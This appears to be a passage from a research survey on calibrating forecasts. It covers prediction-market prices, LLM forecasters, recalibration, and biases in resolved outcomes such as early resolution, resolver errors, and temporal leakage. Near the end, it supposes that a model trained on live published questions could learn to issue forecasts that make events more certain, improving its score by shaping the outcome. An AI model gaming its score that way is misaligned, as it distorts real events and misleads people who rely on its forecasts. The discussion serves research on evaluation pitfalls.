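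In the first row, longshot buyers lost money even though longshots paid off slightly more often than their prices implied. This is possible because a return is the error divided by the price. Suppose one contract costs 1 cent and pays off 0.5% of the time, and another costs 8 cents and pays off 9% of the time. Their returns are −50% and +12.5%, which average −19%, but their errors are −0.5 and +1 points, which average +0.25.

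A price's usefulness as a probability label depends on its error, not on the return from betting at that price. Polymarket's extreme prices were off by less than a percentage point on average. The error was larger in politics and finance, where pooled favorites returned 1.4% and 1.8%, which implies errors of nearly the same size in percentage points. Sports markets didn't show the usual bias.

These averages include purchases from every stage of a market's life, probably including many from the final hours, when the answer was nearly settled. A price of 0.97 a month before resolution could have a larger error. The Kalshi slopes suggest this, since prices in most topics leaned most toward 50%, compared with actual outcomes, at long horizons.

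Economists haven't settled why traders lose money on longshots. Proposed causes include a taste for risky bets, overestimates of small probabilities, disagreement among traders, and trading costs. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe found these losses among traders at every level of experience and in markets without reported fees, so inexperience and fees can't be the whole explanation.

### Whether a price is a probability

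In 2006 the economist Charles Manski questioned whether a market price measures traders' average belief. Suppose traders have equal budgets, care only about expected profit and stake everything on the side they think is underpriced. At a price of 0.70, 70% of the money must go to yes shares and 30% to no shares, because each yes share bought for 0.70 is matched with a no share bought for 0.30. So 70% of the traders think the probability is above 0.70. Their average belief could be almost anywhere between 0.49 (if those traders are barely above 0.70 and the rest say 0) and 0.91 (if those traders are certain and the rest are just below 0.70).

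Justin Wolfers and Eric Zitzewitz replied that real traders don't stake everything on a small disagreement with the price. In a standard model of cautious traders with equal wealth, each trader's stake is proportional to the gap between their belief and the price, so the price that balances purchases and sales is the average belief. Under many other assumptions, the price is still close to the average belief.

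The models' prices can differ by several percentage points. If beliefs are spread evenly between 0.8 and 1, the model with cautious traders gives a price of 0.90, equal to the average belief, while Manski's model gives 0.83. If the average belief is right, Manski's price for the favorite is too low, which is one way a favorite–longshot bias can arise. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* suggests that strong, opposed convictions may similarly keep prices in political markets too close to 50%.

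Under Manski's limits, a price near 0 or 1 must be close to traders' average belief. At a price of 0.97, for example, the average belief lies between 0.94 and 0.999. But traders can all be wrong in the same direction, so even a price that equals their average belief may be a biased estimate of the event's probability. Checking for that bias requires a record of outcomes.

### Markets on people's own goals

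Users of Manifold, a play-money prediction market, often open markets about themselves, such as whether they will finish a thesis draft by Friday. *Crowds Believe in You* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) compared 6,150 of these markets, opened by 1,660 people, with markets about outside events. Earlier laboratory research had found that observers are less optimistic about a person's plans than the person is, so other traders might correct any wishful thinking.

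| | Self-markets | Outside events, other creators |
|---|---|---|
| Markets | 6,150 | 6,272 |
| Average final price | 49.4% | 42.8% |
| Resolved yes | 45.0% | 41.9% |
| Estimated yes rate at a price of 50% | 39% | 47% |
| Overestimate at prices of 20–80% | 9.4 points | 1.2 points |
| Brier score | 0.105 | 0.049 |
| Reliability (error) | 0.004 | 0.001 |
| Resolution | 0.146 | 0.195 |

Overall, final prices were 4.4 points too high in self-markets, which people open about themselves, and 0.9 points too high in markets about outside events. Part of this gap arises because self-markets are smaller and end at different prices. The gap was 2.2 points between comparable markets at the same price, and 1.9 points between markets that people opened about themselves and those the same people opened about other things. Both kinds of market were close to calibrated at prices near 0 and 1.

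The outside markets' average error of 0.9 points understates their miscalibration because errors in opposite directions mostly cancel. Their fitted slope was 1.32, so a price of 80% corresponds to a probability of about 85%, and a price of 20% to about 13%.

The optimism appeared within a day of trading. It wasn't present in the opening price, which was 50% in 95% of self-markets, and self-markets resolved yes slightly more often than outside markets with the same opening price. The overestimate was largest a week before the close, at 5.3 points relative to outside markets. In markets where the person never traded, it was 7.6 points.

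Chen and colleagues traced each price change to the trader behind it. On the first day, other people's orders moved prices of outside events 4.5 points toward no, closer to how often such events happen. In self-markets, excluding those on outcomes the person wouldn't want, other people's orders moved prices only 0.8 points toward no, although fewer than half of these markets resolved yes. The correction came late, and the person whose goal was at stake supplied 38% of the movement toward the eventual outcome, compared with 9% for the creators of outside markets.

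Market probabilities were barely too high for unwanted outcomes, such as a relapse or an illness. Traders might be siding with the person, or they might be treating a stated goal as evidence that the person will achieve it. The data fit both explanations.

Since the bias is systematic, Chen and colleagues tried to remove it by fitting a correction to markets that had resolved before 2025 and applying it to later ones. The Brier score for self-markets improved by only 1.5%, a change that chance could explain. Even a perfect correction would have helped little, because reliability accounts for just 0.004 of the 0.105 score. The larger weakness was that prices separated successes from failures poorly, and adjusting the prices can't add the missing information.

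A bias of 9.4 percentage points adds only 0.009 to the squared error, so correcting it improves the Brier score only slightly. The bias still matters when the prices are used as training labels, because a model trained on them would learn nearly all of it. The model can identify the questions with higher prices by their opening words, "Will I".

Manifold's self-markets have a median of only nine traders besides the creator, who usually decides how they resolve. Real-money markets on public events may not have the same bias. But a developer who computed a single expected calibration error (ECE) for all of Manifold could easily miss the bias in self-markets.

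### Live win probabilities near 0 and 1

Sports broadcasters publish win probabilities and update them throughout a game. These come from statistical models rather than traders, but they resemble a sequence of later forecasts, and the outcome is known within hours. In *The Blown Lead Paradox*, Pipping-Gamón and Wyner (2026) studied ESPN's win probabilities for 1,848 American football games and 8,276 basketball games from the 2018 to 2024 seasons.

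Pipping-Gamón and Wyner began by comparing forecasts with results at fixed points in the game. An earlier study had used a similar method and found ESPN's basketball forecasts broadly calibrated. Pipping-Gamón and Wyner found that the clear errors in both sports occurred mostly late in the game and at probabilities near 0 and 1.

They then looked at the first moment when a team's published probability reached 0.95. This is a fair test because anyone watching can identify that moment without knowing the final result. In basketball, the forecasts at that moment implied a 4.2% chance of losing, but the teams lost 6.5% of the time, a gap of 2.3 percentage points (95% interval 1.4 to 3.2). In football, the gap was 1.3 percentage points, which chance could explain.

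A developer who labels a question as soon as its forecast passes 0.95 does much the same thing. The labels here would have averaged about 0.958, when the correct average was 0.935. This error in probability is small, but it understates the number of upsets by about a third.

Another test used the highest win probability that the losing team reached. In November 2019 the Chicago Bulls reached 0.969 against the Los Angeles Lakers and lost. Such losses are more common than they sound, even with perfect forecasts. Suppose two teams are evenly matched and the win probability moves without jumps. Every winner must pass through 0.95, and 95% of the teams that reach 0.95 win. Each team therefore reaches 0.95 in 0.5/0.95, or 52.6%, of games and loses 5% of those, which is 2.6% of all games. Counting both teams, the loser reaches 0.95 in 5.3% of games.

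Pipping-Gamón and Wyner compared each losing team's peak win probability with the distribution that calibrated forecasts would produce. In basketball, 6.3% of games fell in the most extreme 5% of that distribution, so the forecasts produced too many severe collapses. The football forecasts showed no such excess. The true peak can fall between published updates, which makes the test less likely to find an excess when forecasts are calibrated.

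### Language models over a market's life

Where no market exists, the proposed substitute for a market price is a model's own later forecast. *TimeSeek* (Lee, Mostafa and Shastri, 2026) compared such forecasts with prices as questions got older. Ten models forecast 150 Kalshi markets at five points between opening and closing. They were not given the price, and their web search was limited to material from before each forecast date. All the markets resolved after October 2025, the latest of the models' stated knowledge cutoffs.

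The measure is the Brier skill score, which is 1 minus the ratio of the model's Brier score to the market's. A score of 0 means the model's mean squared error equals the market's, and −1 means it is twice as large.

| Model | Just after opening | 25% | 50% | 75% | Just before closing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | +0.17 | +0.06 | −0.14 | −0.17 | −0.83 |
| GPT-5.2 | +0.09 | −0.10 | −0.34 | −0.60 | −0.96 |
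| Gemini 3 Pro | −0.08 | −0.25 | −0.37 | −0.51 | −0.73 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.13 | −0.40 | −0.96 | −1.02 | −1.33 |

Four of the ten models beat the market just after opening, and none did just before closing. The skill score divides by the market's error, which shrinks as news arrives, so the fall in the models' scores doesn't mean their forecasts got worse. A model's late forecast may well be more accurate than its early one and still be much less accurate than the market price.

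The models also did worst on markets priced below 10% or above 90%, where every model had at least 1.69 times the market's squared error. When Claude Opus 4.5's forecast differed from such a price by more than 20 points, the forecast was closer to the outcome only 20% of the time, compared with 81% when the price was near 50%. The results have no confidence intervals, and each model's 750 forecasts cover only 150 markets. Still, the results suggest that the market is a better source of late, extreme labels than the models are.

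Newer agents forecast better, at least early in a market. Wang, Wang and Deng (2026), in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, gave agents 287 questions dated July 1, 2026, and sources from before that date. The leading group, which included GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, about matched Polymarket on the 54 questions that had a price. The best agent's Brier score on the full set was about 0.17. Each question had one forecast date, so the test doesn't show whether these agents still match the market closer to resolution.

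Agents' accuracy with search depended more on how much they read than on how well they forecast without it. Claude Opus 5.5 was the most accurate model without tools, but it read less than one page per question and gained little from searching. A later forecast is useful for self-labeling only if it reflects the later news. The 287 questions are too few to measure calibration precisely. If the forecasts are spread evenly over ten bins, even a perfectly calibrated agent would have an expected ECE of about 0.06.

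### Stated confidence and internal signals

The probability a model states may be less accurate than one estimated from its internal activations. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) tested this in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* using probes, small classifiers that read those activations. They trained each probe on whether the model's answers to past questions were correct, without changing the model. The questions were open-ended and generated from news, so ECE here compares confidence in the chosen answers with how often they were correct.

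| Model and questions | ECE, stated confidence | ECE, probe |
|---|---|---|
| Eternis-Forecaster 8B, same kind as in training | 0.093 | 0.044 |
| Eternis-Forecaster 8B, sports news | 0.089 | 0.064 |
| Eternis-Forecaster 8B, Al Jazeera news | 0.178 | 0.140 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.287 | 0.054 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.255 | 0.102 |

Eternis-Forecaster, which was trained with reinforcement learning for forecasting, had nearly calibrated confidence below 0.5 but much too high confidence above that. Answers with a stated confidence of 0.93 were right 70% of the time, and answers at 0.75 only 44%. A developer who kept only this model's most confident forecasts as labels would select from the range where it was most overconfident.

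On the first set of questions, the probe and the stated confidence were equally good at ranking right answers above wrong ones (AUROC of about 0.76). The probe's advantage there may therefore come mainly from learning the right scale from outcomes, and a simple correction of the stated confidence might do about as well. In a separate test on mathematics problems, a corrected version of one trained model's stated confidence had a slightly lower ECE than the probe (0.125 against 0.143). For the two GLM models, the probes also ranked answers better, though for GLM-4.7-Flash that advantage was uncertain once Sarfati and colleagues removed cases where the reasoning had already revealed the answer.

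More reasoning doesn't correct the model's stated confidence. When Sarfati and colleagues made a 32-billion-parameter version answer immediately, its stated confidence was nearly the same as after reasoning. The written reasoning is also an unreliable way to audit a forecast. They removed news articles from the smaller model's prompt one at a time, and in 23% of the cases where this clearly changed the forecast, the reasoning didn't change beyond its normal variation.

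### Recalibration by Platt scaling

The usual correction is Platt scaling, which is the same log-odds correction as for the Kalshi prices. For a forecast f, a slope a and an intercept b, the formula is

corrected forecast = σ(a · logit(f) + b)

Here logit(f) is ln(f/(1 − f)), and σ is its inverse. One chooses the a and b that give the corrected forecasts the best logarithmic score on past outcomes. If a is positive, the correction keeps the forecasts in the same order, so it can't improve their ranking.

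Recalibration can greatly improve a model's forecasts when its probabilities are badly calibrated. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) fitted the correction on half of the cases in each subject area and applied it to the other half. This lowered the Brier scores of four models not trained for the task by 0.077 to 0.102, and those of three trained models by only 0.001 to 0.007.

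The right correction differs between systems, even in direction. In *AIA Forecaster* (2025), Platt scaling improved accuracy by pushing forecasts toward 0 and 1. In *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* (2026), forecasts needed to be less extreme. On one question set, the fitted values were a = 0.562 and b = −0.508, which turn a forecast of 0.90 into 0.67 and 0.50 into 0.38. The best values for a second question set were substantially different.

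A single system can also need different corrections for questions from different sources. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) found its model overconfident on Polymarket questions and underconfident on questions from dbnomics, a collection of economic data. It therefore fitted one shared slope and a separate adjustment for each source. Its reported results may be somewhat optimistic, because the data used to fit the correction for a forecast could include forecasts of the same question from other dates.

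These corrections assume that the errors stay the same after the fitting period. If political prices stopped being too close to 50%, the old slope of 1.83 would turn a correct 0.70 into 0.83 and a correct 0.97 into 0.998. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* leaves open whether its patterns are stable over time. Fitting on earlier questions and testing on later ones, as Chen and colleagues did, is a safer check than a random split, which mixes the two periods and can hide a change.

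A model's calibration errors are especially likely to change while it is still learning. A correction that works for the untrained model could badly distort its forecasts a few hundred updates later. A developer who labels questions with the current model's later forecasts would have to keep refitting the correction, and each refit requires newly resolved questions.

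## When resolved outcomes are themselves biased

The calibration tables and corrections in the previous section rely on recorded outcomes being unbiased draws from the event probabilities. This holds only if each question entered the data for reasons unrelated to its answer and the recorded answer is correct. The forecaster must also have had no information from after the question date, because such information makes the question easier than intended.

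ECE can't reveal biased outcomes, because it compares the forecasts with those same outcomes. If events with a probability of 0.30 are recorded as happening 39% of the time, a forecaster who correctly says 0.30 has an ECE of 0.09, and one who says 0.39 has an ECE of zero. Training a model on those outcomes also rewards it for forecasting 0.39.

### Questions that resolve early

Suppose 100 questions open in January, each asking whether some event will happen by December. Thirty will resolve yes, 15 of them by the end of June. None can resolve no before December, because until then the event might still happen. Someone who collects the resolved questions at the end of June gets 15 questions, all resolved yes.

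Adding 100 questions with a June deadline, 30 of which also resolve yes, brings the collection to 115 questions and 45 yes answers, or 39%, although every event had a probability of 0.30. A model trained on this collection learns to forecast 0.39 if it can't distinguish the two kinds of question, but 0.30 for June and 1 for December if it uses the deadlines.

The spacecraft question from the first section is an example. Its deadline was June 2024 and it resolved yes in March, so a data set collected in April would include it only because the mission succeeded.

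Lehmann (2025), in *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events*, simulated 100,000 events and a forecaster who knew the exact chance of each. At every check before the last deadline, these perfect forecasts looked too low. Among 2,018 resolved Metaculus questions, Lehmann found 35 whose deadlines were still in the future, and including them raised the observed frequency of events, for given forecasts, by 1.47 percentage points. The shift would be larger in a collection with more long-running questions.

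The remedy is to keep only questions originally due to close by the collection date, regardless of when they resolved. In the example, this removes all the December questions, including the 15 with answers. A question's deadline is public on the question date, so choosing by deadline respects Dawid's limit on selection rules. Turtel and colleagues used this filter for their test set but list it among the extra precautions for testing, so their training questions may still have the bias.

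The filter rules out long forecasts. The US Geological Survey's 2008 earthquake forecasts for California cover 30 years, so nobody can check them fairly until 2038. Lehmann notes that giving a separate probability for each year would have avoided the wait.

If the data include the original deadlines, this fault is easy to find by checking how many of the questions with deadlines after the collection date resolved yes. Without the deadlines, the consistency checks described by Xu et al. can still catch some of the damage in a trained model. These checks need no outcomes, because they test whether a set of forecasts obeys the rules of probability. For example, a model that gives 0.39 to an event and 0.70 to its not happening must be wrong about at least one of them. However, forecasts of 0.39 and 0.61 would pass because they sum to 1, even though they are also wrong here.

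*Time preference effects in forecasting* (2026) warns that sorting questions by how long they actually took to resolve brings the bias back. Events that came sooner than expected end up in the quick group and events that took longer end up in the slow group, so even a perfect forecaster looks miscalibrated within each group. Calibration tables by time to resolution are therefore safest for events with a fixed date, such as a basketball game or a day's temperature.

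### Questions that give away the answer

A forecaster who knows when the test takes place can exploit this selection. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a question from a time traveler. If a visitor from 2035 who can already grade the answer asks whether people will find alien life before 2040, the answer must be yes, because a no could not be confirmed until 2040.

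The fact that a question has already resolved can also reveal that its answer is no. Suppose a 2021 question asks whether Queen Elizabeth II will live to 100. She would have reached that age in 2026, so if the question has an answer in 2025, the answer is no. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in Halawi and colleagues' data, and at least 10% in another data set, had resolved early in a way that made forecasting unnecessary. They recommend keeping a question only if every possible answer could have been confirmed by the time of the test.

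Questions that a language model writes from later news are similarly biased, because newspapers mostly report things that happened. One such question asked whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. Hardly anyone would have thought to ask this beforehand, so a forecaster who recognizes this kind of question can safely answer yes.

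To measure such giveaways, Paleka and colleagues trained DeBERTa, a small language model from 2021, on earlier questions and gave it no news. On one news-based data set, it picked the right answer out of four up to 80% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. On yes/no questions from Metaculus, it was right 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This test is easy to run on any data set, though some of what the small model learns may be real regularities that a good forecaster would also use.

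Questions that give away their answers can also harm training. Chandak and colleagues discarded about 90% of their news-generated questions before training. When they skipped the step that removed leaked answers, training made the model worse at forecasting, perhaps because it learned shortcuts.

Filters meant to keep a data set interesting can introduce the same kind of bias. *Forecast-Dojo* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) built a training and test collection from Polymarket events and removed those where the market had given the actual outcome a probability near 1. That rule keeps events where the market gave a probability near 1 to an outcome that didn't happen. Suppose 100 events trade at a correct price of 0.97, and such a filter removes all 97 that happen. The remaining three all resolved no, so events priced at 0.97 appear never to happen. Removing events by price alone would avoid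 this. Anyone with the selection code can find the fault by looking for steps that use the outcome.

Some questions never resolve. Chen and colleagues' study of Manifold users' goals started from 140,090 yes/no markets, of which 98,456 had resolved yes or no. If people who give up on a goal also tend to abandon the market about it, the missing outcomes are mostly no. Chen and colleagues tested how much the missing outcomes could matter by counting them all as no and then all as yes. This method requires no assumption about why outcomes are missing, but it can give a wide range. For example, if 70 of 100 markets resolve and 35 of those resolve yes, the share of yes outcomes among all 100 lies between 35% and 65%.

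### Wrong answers

Suppose whoever resolves the questions records a share e₀ of true no answers as yes, and a share e₁ of true yes answers as no. For an event with probability p, the recorded answer then averages

(1 − e₁)p + e₀(1 − p)

If a resolver mislabels 5% of true yes outcomes and 5% of true no outcomes, an event with a probability of 0.02 is recorded as yes with probability 0.95 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.98 = 0.068. Nearly three quarters of the recorded yes answers for such events are wrong. The errors cancel for events with a probability of 0.50, but events with a probability of 0.97 are recorded as yes with probability 0.923. A developer who checks whether a market's extreme prices are calibrated might therefore blame the market for the resolver's errors.

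*Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) estimates that its automated resolver had an error rate of 4.9%, with a 95% interval from 1.6% to 9.8%. Language-model agents resolved 1,499 questions, and a hired expert checked 100 of them. The expert found one false yes, one false no and two answers to questions that should have been void.

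About 29% of their questions resolved yes, so the false yes and the false no suggest that e₀ is around 1.5% and e₁ around 3.5%. Those rates would turn 0.02 into 0.034. With only one mistake of each kind, either rate could easily be several times higher. *CruxBench* (Dai, Piao and colleagues, 2026) found a similar overall error rate in a hand check of roughly 160 automated resolutions, of which 96.9% were correct.

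Weaker models resolve questions much less accurately. In *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, Kota (2026) had three of them resolve 1,189 Kalshi questions from the same search results. Their weighted vote matched Kalshi's answer 83.4% of the time. Agreement ranged from 93% for sports to 58% for questions about companies. If the vote were wrong equally often for events that happened and events that didn't, events with a probability of 2% would be labeled as having happened 18% of the time.

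Voting helped little because the models tended to make the same mistakes. When DeepSeek V3 was wrong, Llama 3.3 was also wrong 77% of the time. Keeping only the 47% of questions where all three models agreed with high confidence raised accuracy to 97.9%, but filtering this way can reintroduce selection bias if yes outcomes are easier to confirm than no outcomes.

Bosse and colleagues explain why resolved outcomes are often biased. If a search finds no report of a US attack on Greenland, there almost certainly wasn't one, but finding no report that the US Treasury added five names to a sanctions list proves little, because few outlets would cover it.

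Human resolvers face a different problem with questions that have no clear answer. *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (Wen, Zhou and Huang, 2026) describes a Polymarket event on whether Volodymyr Zelensky would wear a suit before July 2025. Zelensky went to a NATO summit in a dark jacket, shirt and trousers, and traders disputed whether this was a suit. Holders of the cryptocurrency token UMA, who settle such disputes by vote, decided that it wasn't. The market's price was therefore a forecast of how UMA holders would vote as much as of what Zelensky would wear.

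Only 558 of about 140,000 events on Polymarket were disputed. The best model that Wen and colleagues tested agreed with the final ruling in 89.6% of 259 disputed markets, but matching a contested vote doesn't necessarily make the model right.

Errors in recorded outcomes also change which forecasts score best. If 5% of yes outcomes are recorded as no and 5% of no outcomes as yes, an event with a probability of 0.001 is recorded as yes with a probability of about 0.051. Forecasting 0.051 instead of 0.001 improves the expected Brier score by only 0.0025, but it improves the expected logarithmic score by 0.15, because the logarithmic score heavily penalizes a forecast of 0.001 each time a no is recorded as yes. Paleka and colleagues consider a forecaster who knows the true probabilities, which are spread evenly between 0 and 1. At this error rate, the forecaster can improve the expected logarithmic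 score by never forecasting below 0.09 or above 0.91.

The direct way to detect resolver error is to resolve a random sample of questions again by hand. Bosse and colleagues' expert needed 13 minutes per question on average, so 300 questions would take about 65 hours. If all 300 answers are right, the error rate is probably below 1%. For rare events, checking every recorded yes is more efficient. In the example with 5% errors and a probability of 0.02, the recorded yes answers make up 7% of the questions and contain 98% of the mistakes.

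A low ECE is especially weak evidence of good calibration when the same model makes the forecasts and resolves the questions. If the model misreads a report in February and forecasts 0.97, then misreads it again in March and records a yes, the mistake counts as a success. A developer who labels questions with a model's own later forecasts, as Lee and colleagues propose, should therefore not use that model to resolve the questions that check its ECE.

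### Information from after the question date

Even when outcomes are correct and fairly sampled, a forecast can draw on information that nobody had on the question date. Suppose a set of events each had a probability of 0.5, and a model finds the answers to half of them online. It forecasts 0 or 1 for those and 0.5 for the rest. Apart from sampling noise, its ECE is zero and its Brier score is 0.125, while a forecaster without the answers would score 0.25. The model looks well calibrated and skillful, but on questions that are still open it could only forecast 0.5.

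Search engines are a common source of such leaks. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) took 393 resolved Metaculus questions and asked Google only for pages from before each question opened. For 71% of the questions, at least one page contained a strong clue from after that date, and for 41% a page gave the answer outright. DuckDuckGo's figures were 81% and 55%.

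Web pages keep changing after the date search engines assign them. One database of missile launches first appeared in 2017 but listed launches up to 2023. Old articles can have sidebars with new headlines. An omission can also leak the answer. If a timeline of conflict between the US and Iran runs to 2025 and mentions no war, it shows that there was none by 2024.

El Lahib and colleagues then tested the effect on 93 questions for which some page gave the answer. The model gpt-oss-120b had a Brier score of 0.242 with clean pages and 0.108 with pages that contained strong clues or the answer. The effect on a typical set of questions would be smaller, since many questions have no page that gives the answer.

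Forecasting systems use several defenses against leaks of later information. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* filters search results by date, has a language model check the remaining results for leaks, blocks the sites that resolve the questions, and limits the dates its data tools can return. Turtel and colleagues used OpenAI's o3 to flag test questions whose news contained later information, and excluded them. But excluding whole questions can bias the sample, because an event that happened probably leaves more stray reports than one that didn't. If leaks affect 10 of 30 questions that resolved yes and 5 of 70 that resolved no, excluding those 15 questions lowers the share of yes answers from 30% to 24%.

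The order of search results can also leak information about later events. Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with a date limit of December 2018, and the results prominently featured the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which became widely known only with Covid. El Lahib and colleagues recommend searching frozen, dated copies of the web. These copies exclude later edits, but a modern search engine could still rank the old pages using later information.

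A model's training data can also contain the answers. Researchers usually check for this by comparing the model's scores on questions that resolved before and after its training cutoff, and they treat better scores on the older questions as a sign of memorization. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, ran a version of this check on five leading models, using only questions that resolved after each model's cutoff. None of the models could have memorized an answer, but four of the five did better on the earlier questions and so failed the check. A model's training data is legitimately more informative about events soon after its cutoff than about later ones.

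A sudden drop in accuracy right at the cutoff is better evidence, because ordinary knowledge goes out of date gradually. Zhang and Stadie found such a drop for GPT-5.5. Relative to forecasts that other models had made in real time, its Brier score was 0.078 better on questions that resolved in the 90 days before its December 2025 cutoff than on questions that resolved in the 90 days after. They found no significant drop at the cutoffs of DeepSeek V3.1 or Kimi K2.6, though their test could have missed a drop smaller than about 0.05.

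Even a partial memory of an outcome can improve a model's score a lot. Suppose a model would forecast 0.4 without this memory, and the event happened. If a partly remembered report moves the forecast halfway to 1, the forecast becomes 0.7 and the squared error falls from 0.36 to 0.09. That is three quarters of the improvement the model would get from knowing the outcome.

Later training data can also make forecasts worse. *Does Training on Future Data Pay?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared financial models trained only on data from before the forecast year with versions trained on up to three more years of data. When the training data were US stock returns, the versions trained on later data had larger errors in 18 of 20 comparisons for the US market. A poor score on past questions therefore doesn't show that a model had no later information.

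### Forecasts that change the event

Lee and colleagues list self-fulfilling predictions among the challenges for AI forecasting. Suppose a bank has a 10% chance of failing if nobody publishes a forecast, and a published forecast f raises that chance to 0.1 + 0.8f because depositors read it and withdraw their money. A forecast of 0.5 then makes the chance 0.5. If a forecaster publishes 0.5 for many such banks, half of them fail and the ECE is zero, but the forecasts caused most of those failures.

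The Brier score is no longer proper in this situation, because the forecast now affects the event's own uncertainty, p(1 − p). The expected score works out to

0.1 + 0.6f − 0.6f²

A published forecast can influence the event it predicts. Suppose an event has a probability of 0.5 if the published forecast is 0.5, 0.9 if the forecast is 1, and 0.1 if the forecast is 0. The expected Brier score, where lower is better, is then 0.25 for the calibrated forecast of 0.5 and 0.10 for a forecast of 0 or 1. A model trained on live questions with published forecasts could therefore learn to give forecasts that make events more certain. Training on past questions doesn't allow this, because the model's forecasts come after the events. But traders could see the market prices at the time, so a developer who uses those prices as labels includes any influence they had on the events.

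Publishing a forecast can also prevent the event it predicts. Suppose a disease outbreak has a 90% chance unless officials act, and they cut the chance to 10% whenever the published forecast is 0.5 or higher. Any published forecast will then differ from the actual probability by at least 0.4, however much the forecaster knows.

People create some markets partly to influence the outcome. Manifold suggests that users motivate themselves by betting yes on their own goals and letting other people bet no. If this works, a yes resolution partly reflects the market's effect on the user.

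The cleanest way to detect whether forecasts influence outcomes is to publish a random half of the forecasts and keep the rest secret until the questions resolve. In the bank example, half of the banks with a published forecast of 0.5 would fail, compared with a tenth of the banks with a secret forecast of 0.5. Nobody can keep a public market's prices secret, so the market's calibration is easiest to interpret on questions about things traders can't affect, such as earthquakes and the weather.
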